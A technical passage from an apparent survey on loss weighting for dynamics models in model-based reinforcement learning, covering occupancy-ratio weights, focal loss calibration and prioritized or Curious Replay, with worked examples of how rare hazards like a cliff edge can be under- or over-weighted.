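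The weights also behaved as intended. The first half of one buffer came from random actions, and the second half came from a policy at successive stages of training. Weights for the fully trained policy stayed low over the first half and rose through the second. The rise began well before the newest data, so TOM was not simply favouring recent transitions.

### Weighting by the policy that collected the data

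Wang and colleagues' method, PDML, gives all data from the same past policy the same weight. The weight for an old policy $\pi_i$ is proportional to $1/\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is the average distance between that policy's action probabilities and the current policy's, over the states in the buffer. The current policy's data always get the largest weight. Under their bound, it would be best to use only the closest policy's data, but each policy collects too few transitions to train a model on those alone.

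PDML lowered the model's error on the current policy's transitions. Wang and colleagues compared its returns with plain MBPO and with weights that decay with the age of the data, for which they tried four decay rates:

| Task | MBPO | Best age-based weights | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Favouring recent data therefore accounts for roughly 30% to 60% of the gain. Ma and colleagues compared TOM with an earlier, age-based version of Wang and colleagues' method. That version led at first on Hopper and Walker but finished below TOM. The comparison does not show whether TOM would beat weights based on policy distance.

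Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model fitted this way may generalize poorly and may suit exploration-oriented tasks less well.

### Estimating the ratio

Neither occupancy is known exactly, and errors in the ratio directly affect the loss. Large ratios also reduce the effective sample size, even when they are correct. For example, if the policy spends 20% of its time on a stretch that supplies 10 of 10,000 logged transitions, each of those 10 gets a weight of 200, and the effective sample size falls to about 250.

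For value functions, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) reports that multiplying the loss by estimated ratios hurt performance, probably because the gradients became noisier. It therefore uses the ratios as sampling probabilities instead. TOM and PDML also sample by weight, which reduces gradient noise but adds no new data.

There are two main ways to estimate the ratio. TOM uses a classifier, as do Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, who compare a small buffer of recent data with a large buffer of older data. AMPL instead uses an equation that the correct weights satisfy for any function $Q$:

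$$\mathbb{E}_D[w(s,a)\,Q(s,a)] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_D[w(s,a)\,Q(s',a')] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]$$

Here $a'$ and $a_0$ are actions chosen by the current policy, and $s_0$ is a starting state. AMPL adjusts $w$ until the two sides match for the current value function. This avoids the unstable two-sided optimization that earlier estimators needed. However, many sets of weights can satisfy one equation, even though $Q$ adds further conditions as it changes during training. Yang and colleagues prove that the underlying update converges if there are finitely many states and actions and the current policy is close to the logging policy. When the two policies are close, the weights are close to 1 and matter least.

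A classifier is particularly unreliable for states the policy seldom visits. Suppose 0.01% of the current policy's steps are near the cliff edge. A sample of 1,000 steps then has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the classifier will push the edge's weight toward zero. If the sample contains one, the estimated visit rate will be ten times too high.

### Hazards that the policy avoids

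Even with perfect estimates, these weights can be close to zero for the data that taught a policy to avoid a hazard. Suppose 2% of the logged transitions lie near the cliff edge, most of them from early policies that drove there and sometimes fell. The current policy spends 0.01% of its steps near the edge, so the weight there is $0.0001/0.02 = 0.005$. In a log of 10,000 transitions, the 200 from the edge together count for about as much as one ordinary transition.

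A flexible model trained for long enough would still fit the edge, because input weights then have no effect. A smaller or less trained model may smooth over the edge to fit the inland ground more closely. The weights can therefore make hazard predictions worse under the same conditions in which they improve the rest of the model.

If the model fails to represent the edge, the cliff track looks safe and 2 points better than the detour, so the planner takes it. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes this mechanism in regions with little data, where the model may greatly underestimate the cost and the learned policy then favors those regions. An agent that keeps collecting data may recover, since driving along the edge raises the weight there, but it may have to fall again first. An agent that learns from a fixed log gets no such correction before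 deployment.

The return bound does not prevent this, because it covers only the policy that sets the weights. Suppose the model misses a 5% risk of a 100-point fall, an error of 5 points per visit to the edge. The error averages 0.0005 points per step for a policy that spends 0.01% of its steps at the edge, but 1 point per step for an alternative that spends 20% of its steps there. A planner that compares the two policies needs accurate predictions for both.

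By contrast, Sinha and colleagues argue that a large value-function error in a state the policy almost never reaches has little effect on the next policy update. This argument is reasonable for an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, using actions the policy already takes. It is much weaker for a planner that searches freely over action sequences, because the planner can choose the cliff track immediately.

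The experiments on TOM and PDML report returns but not hazard recall, so they do not test for this failure directly. Their gains on Hopper and Humanoid, where return depends on staying upright, suggest that the failure did not outweigh the methods' benefits there. But a hopping robot is always close to falling, so its recent data still includes many states just before a fall, whereas a vehicle that takes the inland route can have no recent data from near the cliff.

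### Ways to keep the hazard in the training data

Three possible remedies are to cap or flatten the weights, to count the states that the planner considers, and to mix in data drawn uniformly from the buffer. They give the edge very different weights:

| Weighting scheme | Weight at the edge | Ordinary transitions that the 200 edge transitions equal |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy ratio | 0.005 | 1 |
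| Occupancy ratio, capped at 10 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Square root of the ratio, rescaled to average 1 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Half occupancy ratio, half uniform | 0.50 | 100 |
| States the planner considers, if 5% are near the edge | 2.5 | 500 |

Capping reduces the variance from very large weights but leaves small ones unchanged, while flattening also raises the small ones. Sinha and colleagues flatten their ratios by an adjustable amount and rescale them to average 1. Their full method learned faster than other replay schemes on four of five robot tasks with one algorithm and on all five with another. In those tests, they weighted the value function's loss, not a dynamics model's, and did not measure hazards.

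In principle, weighting by the states the planner considers fits the problem best, because a planner must evaluate the cliff track to reject it. TOM, PDML and AMPL do not count rejected plans. The closest method, by Hishinuma and Senda, estimates the weights from full-length rollouts in the model, according to Wei and colleagues. But those rollouts estimate the current policy's occupancy, so they would also miss a track that the policy avoids.

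Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, in which the weights follow whichever policy would expose the model's largest errors. They focused on logs from a single policy that chooses its actions selectively. In one example, a controller pushes a ball up toward a target line, and pushes harder the lower the ball is. Hard pushes therefore occur with low positions in the log, and an ordinary model predicted that pushing harder would lower the ball. Weighting a varied buffer toward one such policy could create a similarly misleading pattern.

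Their method, GALILEO, approximates the loss

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\beta,\;s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ is the worst-case policy. Left unrestrained, $\beta$ would put all the weight on the single worst point, so Chen and colleagues penalize concentrated distributions. The resulting weights are larger where the model's simulated transitions look unlike real ones, and also where the environment is more random. On the plateau, the second property would emphasize the loose gravel.

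On simulated robots, GALILEO had slightly higher error than ordinary training on the training data, but lower error on data from other policies. Chen and colleagues also optimized new policies inside the models, over 10 to 40 steps. On a scale where 100 is the return from optimizing in the real simulator, policies from GALILEO's models averaged 51 and policies from ordinarily trained models averaged 21. No method produced a reasonable policy for half-cheetah. The results support preparing a model for policies other than the current one, though none of these tests examined a rare hazard separately.

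Mixing has the most direct support in model learning. *Agnostic System Identification* analyses DAgger, which draws half of each new batch from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's runs with added noise. DAgger's guarantee compares the learned policy with any alternative policy, and weakens as the alternative spends more time where exploration data are scarce. If 2% of the exploration data lie near the edge, an alternative that spends 20% of its steps there multiplies the guarantee's model-error term by at least 10.

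The even split keeps the exploration data from becoming too small a share to affect the model much. In tests on a simulated helicopter, a rival method that collected expert data only in the first round, and then relied on its own policies, improved at first and then stopped. DAgger performed well at both hovering and a circling manoeuvre with every exploration distribution tried. It also beat models trained on exploration data alone.

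These experiments mixed newly collected data rather than reweighting an existing buffer. Applied to a buffer, the same split gives the weight $\tfrac12 w + \tfrac12$, which never falls below one half. The experiments measured flying cost, not how accurately the model predicted crashes. In the hovering task, training runs also stopped once the helicopter strayed too far, so the training data included little of what happens after control is lost.

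## Focal loss and other weights based on difficulty

Weights based on difficulty give less weight to transitions that the model already predicts well, so training concentrates on the ones it gets wrong. They require only the model's predictions, whereas value weights require a value function and occupancy weights require an estimate of which states the policy visits.

The best-known version is *focal loss*, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced for finding objects in images. Their detector checked about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them plain background. Each background location added only a small loss, but together they could outweigh the few locations with objects. If $q_t$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, the focal loss is

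$$-\alpha_t\,(1-q_t)^{\gamma}\log q_t$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ is a fixed weight, equal to $\alpha$ for the rare class and $1-\alpha$ for the common one. The exponent $\gamma$ (here not the discount factor) sets how fast the total weight shrinks as the prediction improves. At $\gamma=0$, the weight is just $\alpha_t$. At $\gamma=2$, the log loss is multiplied by a further 0.01 if the model gave the observed outcome a probability of 90%, and by 0.25 if it gave 50%.

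Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma$ mattered more than $\alpha$. Average precision on a standard detection benchmark was 31.1% with the best class weight alone ($\alpha=0.75$) and 34.0% with $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.25$. The second setting gave objects a lower class weight than background because the exponent had already removed most of the loss from easy background.

### Collisions, terminations and continuous states

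In a dynamics model, focal loss suits any discrete prediction, such as whether a step ends in a collision, whether the episode terminates, or whether an action is possible. Suppose one of 1,000 logged steps ends in a fall, and the model predicts a 1% risk at every step. The fall then accounts for 31% of the log loss, but 99.98% of the focal loss at $\gamma=2$. Focal loss adds this emphasis without anyone having to label falls as important. But the weight depends on what happened next, so it is an outcome weight, and it changes as the model learns.

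The focal loss formula does not apply directly to continuous states, because a probability density can exceed 1. One option is to divide the state into bins or tokens, which have ordinary probabilities. Another is to multiply the squared error by a power of the error's size, which gives the loss $|s'-f_\theta(s,a)|^{2+\gamma}$.

This weighting also changes what the model learns. For the one-metre fall with a 1% chance, the best prediction $x$, in metres, at $\gamma=2$ satisfies $x/(1-x)=(0.01/0.99)^{1/3}$, which gives 17.8 centimetres instead of 1 centimetre. A larger $\gamma$ moves the prediction closer to 50 centimetres, halfway between the two outcomes.

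### The probability that focal loss learns

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the prediction that minimizes focal loss gives the highest probability to the outcome that is truly most likely. They also proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above 0, so the probabilities in that prediction can be wrong.

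Let the true chance of a hazard be $p$ and the prediction $q$, with no class weight. The expected loss is

$$-p\,(1-q)^\gamma\log q-(1-p)\,q^\gamma\log(1-q)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$p\,\frac{\varphi(q)}{q}=(1-p)\,\frac{\varphi(1-q)}{1-q},\qquad \varphi(v)=(1-v)^\gamma-\gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\log v$$

At $\gamma=0$, $\varphi$ is 1 everywhere and the solution is $q=p$. At $\gamma=2$ and $p=0.01$, the solution is $q\approx 0.1536$, where $\varphi(q)=1.204$, $\varphi(1-q)=0.067$ and both sides equal 0.078. Komisarenko and Kull (2024) prove in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that the loss is convex in the prediction, so this solution is the minimum. A perfectly trained model therefore predicts a risk of about 15% when the true risk is 1%.

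| True risk | Learned, $\gamma=1$ | Learned, $\gamma=2$ | Learned, fixed weight of 10 on hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 15% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 16% | 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 95% | 84% | 75% | 99.5% |

A fixed weight on hazards raises every predicted risk, whereas focal loss pulls predicted probabilities toward 50%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues call this effect of focal loss underconfidence. When a hazard is rare, the model gives too low a probability that the step will be safe. Focal loss causes no distortion when the outcome is certain or when two outcomes are equally likely.

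The same condition gives the correction. For any number of outcomes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues recover the true probabilities with

$$p_i=\frac{h(q_i)}{\sum_k h(q_k)},\qquad h(v)=\frac{v}{\varphi(v)}$$

Here $h(0.1536)=0.128$ and $h(0.8464)=12.64$, which recovers 1%. The formula has no parameters to fit, so it needs no held-out hazards. If training also used a class weight, the engineer must divide that out too. Komisarenko and Kull show that, with two outcomes, the correction is almost the same as multiplying the log-odds by $0.95\gamma+0.85$, which turns 15.4% into 0.9%.

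The correction assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. It greatly improved calibration on photographs of house numbers but worsened it on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of everyday images. The correction helped less with larger networks or less data. Large networks tend to become overconfident by memorizing their training labels, while focal loss tends to make them underconfident, so the two errors can cancel. Komisarenko and Kull give the same explanation for why classifiers trained with focal loss often look well calibrated on new data.

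Such cancellation is a weak reason to trust a predicted hazard probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found log loss preferable to uncorrected focal loss on most of 30 further datasets. Their main calibration measure also averages over all predictions, so it could look good even if the few predictions near a hazard were far off.

### Which planners the distortion affects

A planner that multiplies probability by harm needs the true probability. With $\gamma=2$ and no correction, the planner on the plateau takes the detour whenever the true risk of a fall exceeds about 0.002%, rather than the correct 2%, as if the penalty for a fall were about 92,000 points.

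If the model predicts only whether a hazard occurs, a higher true risk always gives a higher prediction, so AUROC and planners that rank routes by the risk of a single step are unaffected. A planner that uses a risk threshold needs to convert it. A 50% threshold stays at 50%, but the 2% threshold for the cliff track becomes 19%.

The learned probabilities can rank risks in the wrong order when the model predicts three or more possible outcomes. Suppose that on firm ground the vehicle has a 1% risk of falling and otherwise stays on course. On gravel it has a 5% risk of falling, and otherwise its wheels slip left or right with equal probability. At $\gamma=2$, the formula gives a learned risk of 15% on firm ground and 8.6% on gravel, so the safer route looks more dangerous. The most likely outcome in each state is still correct, which is all that the classification proof guarantees. Predicting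 falls with a separate yes-or-no output avoids the problem, as does correcting the probabilities before comparing them.

### Recent uses in world models

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence is applicable. In STRIPS, a planning language, an action is applicable only if certain facts are true, and taking it makes other facts true or false. They set $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.999$, which gives an inapplicable action 999 times the class weight of an applicable one. They sampled applicable and inapplicable actions equally often when generating the training sequences, so rarity does not explain this choice.

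These settings do not harm a perfectly trained model in these domains, because the domains are deterministic, so every true probability is 0 or 1, and the method rounds predictions at 50% before it extracts rules for the planner. With rules extracted from the better-performing architecture, the planner solved every test problem in four of five large domains and 98% in the fifth, a maze. The main experiments compare architectures, not losses, so they do not show how much focal loss contributed.

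In a random environment, the same settings would make a planner extremely cautious. If an action had a 1% chance of being inapplicable, the model would learn to predict 79%, and rounding at 50% would rule out any action with more than a 0.1% chance of being inapplicable.

*From Forecasting to Planning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a *Dynamic Focal Loss* that weights tokens by whether they changed since the previous frame, rather than by how hard they are to predict. The paper's Policy World Model predicts future video frames from a car's front camera and uses the forecast to plan a route. Each frame has 28 tokens, and up to half of them stay the same from one frame to the next, which encourages the model to predict a static scene. The loss therefore gives a weight of 1 to tokens that changed and a smaller weight, $\beta$, to tokens that did not.

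This weight ignores the model's confidence, so it is a fixed outcome weight on parts of the image. At $\beta=0.4$, a token with a 10% chance of changing would appear to have a 22% chance. Zhao and colleagues varied $\beta$ on nuScenes, a set of recorded driving scenes:

| Weight on unchanged tokens | Video distance from real footage (FVD) | Average route error | Average collision rate of planned routes |
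|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 0.82 m | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 67 | 0.78 m | 0.07% |
| 0.7 | 72 | 0.84 m | 0.09% |
| 1.0 (equal weights) | 97 | 1.04 m | 0.26% |
| 2.0 | 94 | 1.27 m | 0.27% |

Moderate weights improved both the video and the plans. At 0.1, the video was slightly closer to real footage but planning was worse, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the frame predictions overfitting before the planner had finished learning. During pre-training on a larger video collection, the weights cut the video distance from 211 to 118 but barely changed a standard measure of pixel accuracy (20.29 against 20.32). Overall accuracy therefore did not suffer, but it barely reflected the improvement in motion.

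The collision rates measure how often planned routes collide with recorded traffic, not whether the model predicts collisions. Rates this low are also based on few events.

Other driving systems apply focal loss to the collision prediction itself. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) switches from log loss to focal loss when collisions are rare in the data. *RiskWorld* (2026) combines log loss, a Brier-type loss, focal loss and an extra term for the hardest cases. It uses them only in a final stage that adjusts collision probabilities and leaves the scene forecasts unchanged. This protects the forecasts' accuracy but also prevents the focal term from improving them.

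*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared focal loss with duplicating rare scenarios in the training set of a driving planner. The two methods performed similarly overall, but focal loss gave lower route errors in rare scenarios such as turns. Combining them helped little.

### Difficulty that comes from noise

Focal loss gives an error the same weight whether more training could remove it or it comes from randomness. On the plateau's loose gravel, the best possible prediction gives each direction of slip 50%, and no route depends on the direction. The model may already predict the decision-critical braking beside the cliff at 99%, in which case focal loss gives the braking much less weight than the slip.

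Under log loss, a gravel step adds about 69 times as much to the total as a braking step. Under focal loss with $\gamma=2$, it adds about 170,000 times as much. If a small model's braking prediction fell from 99% to 90%, the focal loss on that step would rise by only about 0.001, less than 1% of the loss on one gravel step.

A flexible model can keep both predictions correct, so the weighting harms it less. But it can also memorize which way the wheels slipped on each logged step, and most of the remaining loss can be lowered this way. Faulty data pose a similar risk. If a sensor glitch records a fall on level ground, that record gets nearly full weight because the model predicted a low risk of falling, while the correct records around it get almost none.

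A robust loss limits the influence of outliers, and Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as its opposite. *RiskWorld* uses both, training its predictions of movement with smooth L1, a robust loss, and using focal loss only for collisions.

Despite this objection, some random outcomes are worth modeling with extra capacity, such as the crumbling edge, which is decision-critical. But prediction error does not distinguish the crumbling edge from the gravel, and methods that sample transitions according to their error have the same weakness.

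Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, combined a difficulty weight with a test of relevance. They trained language models to answer questions by searching documents, and to predict the text that each search would return. Their *confidence-adaptive* weight is $(1-q)^\gamma$ with $\gamma=1$, where $q$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the target tokens. They treated the weight as a constant when computing gradients. For a single yes-or-no prediction, the model's predicted odds would then be the square root of the true odds, so it would predict a 1% risk as 9.1%.

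The relevance test scores each sentence of a search result by how likely it makes the agent's actual next response. The agent learns to predict only the high-scoring sentences. Ran and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training | Correct answers, single-step questions | Correct answers, multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.64% | 18.88% |
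| Plus predicting all text, equal weights | 44.32% | 17.71% |
| Plus predicting all text, confidence weights | 44.45% | 20.31% |
| Plus predicting relevant text, equal weights | 44.82% | 21.66% |
| Plus predicting relevant text, confidence weights | 45.77% | 22.06% |

Predicting everything with equal weights slightly lowered accuracy, which Ran and colleagues attribute to noise from irrelevant text. Choosing relevant text helped more than weighting by confidence, which added only 0.40 points on multi-step questions once the text was relevant. That gain is an average over four tests, one of which has only 125 questions, so two more correct answers on that test would produce all of it. Ran and colleagues measured the accuracy of the agents' answers, not their predictions, so the experiment does not show whether the agents learned to predict rare outcomes better.

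This method could hide a rare outcome because all the words in a target share one weight based on their average confidence. If a 50-word target contains 49 words predicted at 99% and one decisive word predicted at 1%, the geometric mean confidence is about 90% and the whole target gets a weight of about 0.1. Focal loss applied to each word separately would give the decisive word a weight of 0.99.

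## Prioritized replay for training the model

Prioritized replay favours difficult transitions by drawing them from the replay buffer more often, which on average has the same effect as raising their weight in the loss. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, designed it for agents that learn a value function and have no dynamics model. They based each transition's priority on its *temporal-difference error* (TD error),

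$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

which is the gap between the value the agent expected and the reward plus discounted value it found one step later. The priority is $p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it above zero, and the chance of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ (not the class weight $\alpha$ in focal loss) controls how closely sampling follows the priorities. Sampling is uniform when $\alpha = 0$ and proportional to priority when $\alpha = 1$.

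Schaul and colleagues illustrated the benefit of prioritized replay with a chain of states in which a wrong action ends the episode and only an unbroken run of right actions earns a reward. With ten states, random play succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes, so the one useful transition is mixed in with many near-identical failures. Prioritized replay learned the correct values in orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform replay. It also beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

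### The correction weights

Drawing some transitions more often changes the objective. To undo this, Schaul and colleagues multiply each drawn transition's update by

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. They also divide all the weights by the largest one, so that the correction only ever shrinks an update. At $\beta=1$, the product $P(i)\,w_i$ is the same for every transition, so the average update points in the same direction as under uniform sampling. Full correction therefore restores the original objective.

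Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 transitions, and the error on the only hazard is 50 times the error on each of the others. At $\alpha=0.7$, the hazard has $50^{0.7}\approx 15.5$ times the sampling weight of any other transition, so it makes up about $15.5/(999+15.5)\approx 1.5\%$ of training samples, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Chance of drawing the hazard | Its relative weight, no correction | Half correction ($\beta=0.5$) | Full correction ($\beta=1$) |
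|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 10.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 15.5 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 50 | 7.1 | 1 |

Prioritized replay with full correction is still useful. At $\alpha=0.7$, training samples the hazard 15 times as often, but each of those updates is about one-fifteenth the size. This reduces the hazard's term in the gradient's variance about 15-fold and raises the terms for ordinary transitions by 1.4%. The model may learn the hazard sooner and more smoothly, but the hazard's weight in the objective does not change.

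Schaul and colleagues used $\alpha=0.6$ and raised $\beta$ steadily from 0.4 to 1 over training. If the errors in the example stayed fixed, the hazard's relative weight would fall from about 4 to 1. They also tried sorting transitions by error and setting each priority to one divided by the rank. This version is less sensitive to outliers. At $\alpha=0.7$, it would draw the hazard 4.2% of the time whether the hazard's error was 50 times the others or only slightly larger.

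### What changes for a dynamics model

TD error measures error in the value estimate, so it can be small for transitions that the dynamics model predicts badly. Suppose a certain step always takes the vehicle over a cliff edge. Once the value function assigns −100 to the state before that step, the TD error is near zero and replay no longer prioritizes the fall, even if the model still predicts level ground. A priority based on the model's own prediction error would keep the fall prioritized until the model had learned it.

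There is also less reason to leave the correction incomplete when training a dynamics model. Schaul and colleagues argue that a small bias matters little until late in training, because the targets in value learning keep changing anyway. A dynamics model's targets are observed next states, and the physics of the cliff usually doesn't change. Without correction, a priority based on prediction error acts as an outcome weight and distorts what the model learns.

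Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, worked out the form of this distortion for squared error. If $e$ is the difference between prediction and target, then

$$|e|\,\nabla\tfrac12 e^2=\nabla\tfrac13|e|^3$$

Sampling in proportion to $|e|$ and minimizing squared error therefore gives the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, as sampling uniformly and minimizing cubed absolute error.

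Like the focal version of squared error, cubed error shifts the best prediction when outcomes are random. For the one-metre fall with a 1% chance, the best prediction becomes a drop of 9.1 centimetres instead of 1. At $\alpha=0.7$ without correction, it is 6.3 centimetres, and full correction brings it back to 1. If the fall is certain given the state and action, the extra sampling stops once the model has learned to predict the fall, because the priority shrinks with the error.

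Pan and colleagues also proved that cubed error can reduce large errors faster early in training. In their example, 1,000 predictions each start with an error of 2, and the learning rates are equal. Cubed error reaches every error level down to about 0.57 at least as soon as squared error does, but takes about three times as long to reach 0.1. This result supports prioritized sampling only indirectly. When all the errors are equal, prioritized sampling is the same as uniform sampling, so the early speed in the example comes from the larger steps of the cubed loss. The constant factor in the equivalence removes that difference in step size.

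### Curious Replay

Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, adapted prioritized replay to Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy on rollouts generated by that model. They had noticed that Dreamer adapted slowly when its surroundings changed, and suspected that uniform replay spent too much training on old experience. Their priority is

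$$p_i=c\,b^{\,v_i}+(|\mathcal{L}_i|+\epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

where $v_i$ counts how often training has used transition $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the world model's loss on it. That loss adds up errors in the predicted image, the reward and the latent state. They set $c=10{,}000$, $b=0.7$ and $\alpha=0.7$. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent collects new transitions and stores each with a count of zero and the maximum priority, 100,000.
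2. Training draws a batch in proportion to the priorities.
3. The world model and policy train on the batch, and the algorithm records the model's loss on each transition.
4. It updates the priorities of those transitions with the formula and adds one to their counts.

The count term shrinks by 30% each time a transition is used, from 10,000 to about 280 after ten uses. It favours new transitions regardless of their content, while the loss term favours those the model predicts badly.

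The algorithm has no correction weights, so the distortion remains. Suppose a model predicts falls with a separate yes-or-no output, and the priority depends only on that output's log loss. Once the count term has faded, a perfectly trained model would predict a risk of about 9% when the true risk is 1%. In Dreamer, the image error is part of the same loss, so the distortion would also depend on how a fall changes the image. A hazard that alters only a few pixels could get little extra priority.

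In the main test of adaptation, an agent explored an empty simulated arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. The agent had no task and used Plan2Explore, a version of Dreamer that rewards the agent for reaching states where several models disagree. Kauvar and colleagues counted the steps until the agent had touched the ball five times. They also tested agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players must gather basic resources before they can reach others, and scored the agents on their success rates across the game's achievements.

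| Replay priority | Steps to fifth contact with the ball | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 370,000 | 14.5% |
| Count only | 220,000 | 16.2% |
| Model loss only | 180,000 | 17.3% |
| Both (Curious Replay) | 50,000 | 19.4% |

Agents that prioritized replay by TD error scored 17.0% on Crafter and made contact with the ball only slightly sooner. In a third test, the movement of three simulated bodies was restricted until step 500,000. By step 750,000, agents with Curious Replay had an average return of 508, compared with 121 for agents with uniform replay.

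Kauvar and colleagues also measured the world model's error on test episodes with the ball, which fell faster with Curious Replay. Even the best of seven models trained with uniform replay failed to reproduce the ball 200,000 steps after it appeared, although the buffer held many images of it. Part of the later difference in error may come from the data, because agents with Curious Replay reached the ball sooner and so collected more informative experience. After the researchers removed the ball, neither method's model forgot it during the rest of the run, but emptying the buffer at the time of removal made the error on the ball much larger.

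This is better evidence than return alone because it shows a model learning something new and initially uncommon. But the measure was image error over whole episodes, not whether the model predicted collisions with the ball. No test involved a rare hazard.

The Crafter results suggest that prioritized replay favors rare experience partly because it is new. Soon after an agent first found iron, the last resource in the chain studied, training had used the steps in which the agent held iron 6.2 times as often as uniform replay would have. In a later snapshot, after the agent had begun to collect iron in about 1% of attempts, the typical sampling probability of such steps was only 1.2 times what it would be under uniform replay. A fall from early in training would similarly lose most of its extra sampling unless the model kept predicting it badly.

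Curious Replay can also reduce performance when the environment does not change. On 20 standard control tasks, DreamerV3 scored about the same with it (735) as without it (740), but the older DreamerV2 dropped from 716 to 644. On one task with sparse rewards, swinging up a pole on a cart, Curious Replay lowered DreamerV3's score from 793 to 346. The Curious Replay scores come from two or three runs per task.

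Kauvar and colleagues addressed the objection that error-based priorities favor noisy transitions. They changed the background at random at every step, and performance did not suffer. However, this noise affects all transitions alike, so it barely changes their relative priorities. A stricter test would add noise to only some transitions, for example by putting loose gravel on one part of the plateau.

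### Other priorities for world models

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, reports that prioritized replay improved performance but keeps uniform replay because it is easier to implement. Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, added priorities to that agent. Each trajectory's score combines its total reward $G_i$, the error $d_i$ in its value estimate and the error $m_i$ in reconstructing its images:

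$$G_i\,(k_1+k_2\,d_i)+k_3\,m_i$$

The weights $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are fixed. The dynamics loss fell faster or further on all five tasks tested, with one or two runs per task.

That result concerns average training loss, not error on held-out data or on hazards. Training loss can be lower because replay selects trajectories that are easier to predict. The formula also multiplies the value error by reward, which could lower the priority of hazardous trajectories. A trajectory that ends in a fall has a total reward of about −100 on the plateau, so the first part of its score is negative and becomes more negative as the value error grows.

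*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) combines Curious Replay's priorities with a loss weight for rare classes, because the paper's world model was slow to learn from rare instances. The weight is the inverse square root of the class's frequency in the buffer, the same rule that equalized learning times in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis of early stopping.

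The driving agent Think2Drive prioritizes frames just before the end of an episode. *CaRL* (2025), which reimplements the method, describes drawing half of the samples uniformly from the buffer and half from the 64 frames before an episode terminates. If an episode ends once per 1,000 frames, each of those 64 frames gets about 17 times the weight of any other. This guarantees that crashes stay in the training data even when the model already predicts them well. But because selection depends on the outcome, it also biases the predicted risk. If a situation has a 1% chance of a crash that ends the episode, and the frame otherwise gets ordinary weight, a model trained this way would learn the risk as about 14%. The description does not include a test of crash prediction.

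### Outdated priorities and missing hazards

Recomputing every priority after each update would be too slow, so prioritized replay updates priorities only for the transitions in the current batch. The rest keep priorities from an older version of the model. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of these outdated priorities on a sine wave that oscillates quickly on the left and slowly on the right, with noise added to the training targets. Prioritized sampling learned faster than uniform sampling when they recomputed all priorities after every batch, but did worse when they updated only those of the sampled points, as agents do in practice.

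They found the same benefit from fresh priorities on Mountain Car, a task where a car must build up speed to leave a valley. They chose a very small network there so that each update would disturb many predictions. Stale priorities may do less harm in larger networks. Kauvar and colleagues, who also update the priorities of only the sampled transitions, saw no sign of harm in their experiments.

An outdated priority could effectively remove a rare hazard from training. In the Atari experiments of Schaul and colleagues, uniform replay used each transition an average of eight times before it left the buffer. Suppose the model's error on a fall happens to be one-fiftieth of the typical error the first time it trains on that transition. At $\alpha=0.7$, prioritized replay would then draw the fall at about one-fifteenth of the average rate, or an average of 0.5 times over a full stay in the buffer.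 The fall would have a 60% chance of never being drawn again, even if later updates made the model predict it poorly.

Prioritized replay does not fix poor coverage, because it can only reweight transitions already in the buffer. When Pan and colleagues cut the training set to 400 points, the advantage of fully updated priorities over uniform sampling shrank considerably.

To address both problems, they search for states where the TD error is currently large, including states the agent has never visited, and use a dynamics model to generate transitions from them. This helps train a value function, but it cannot correct a dynamics model that is missing a cliff, because the model itself generates the outcomes.

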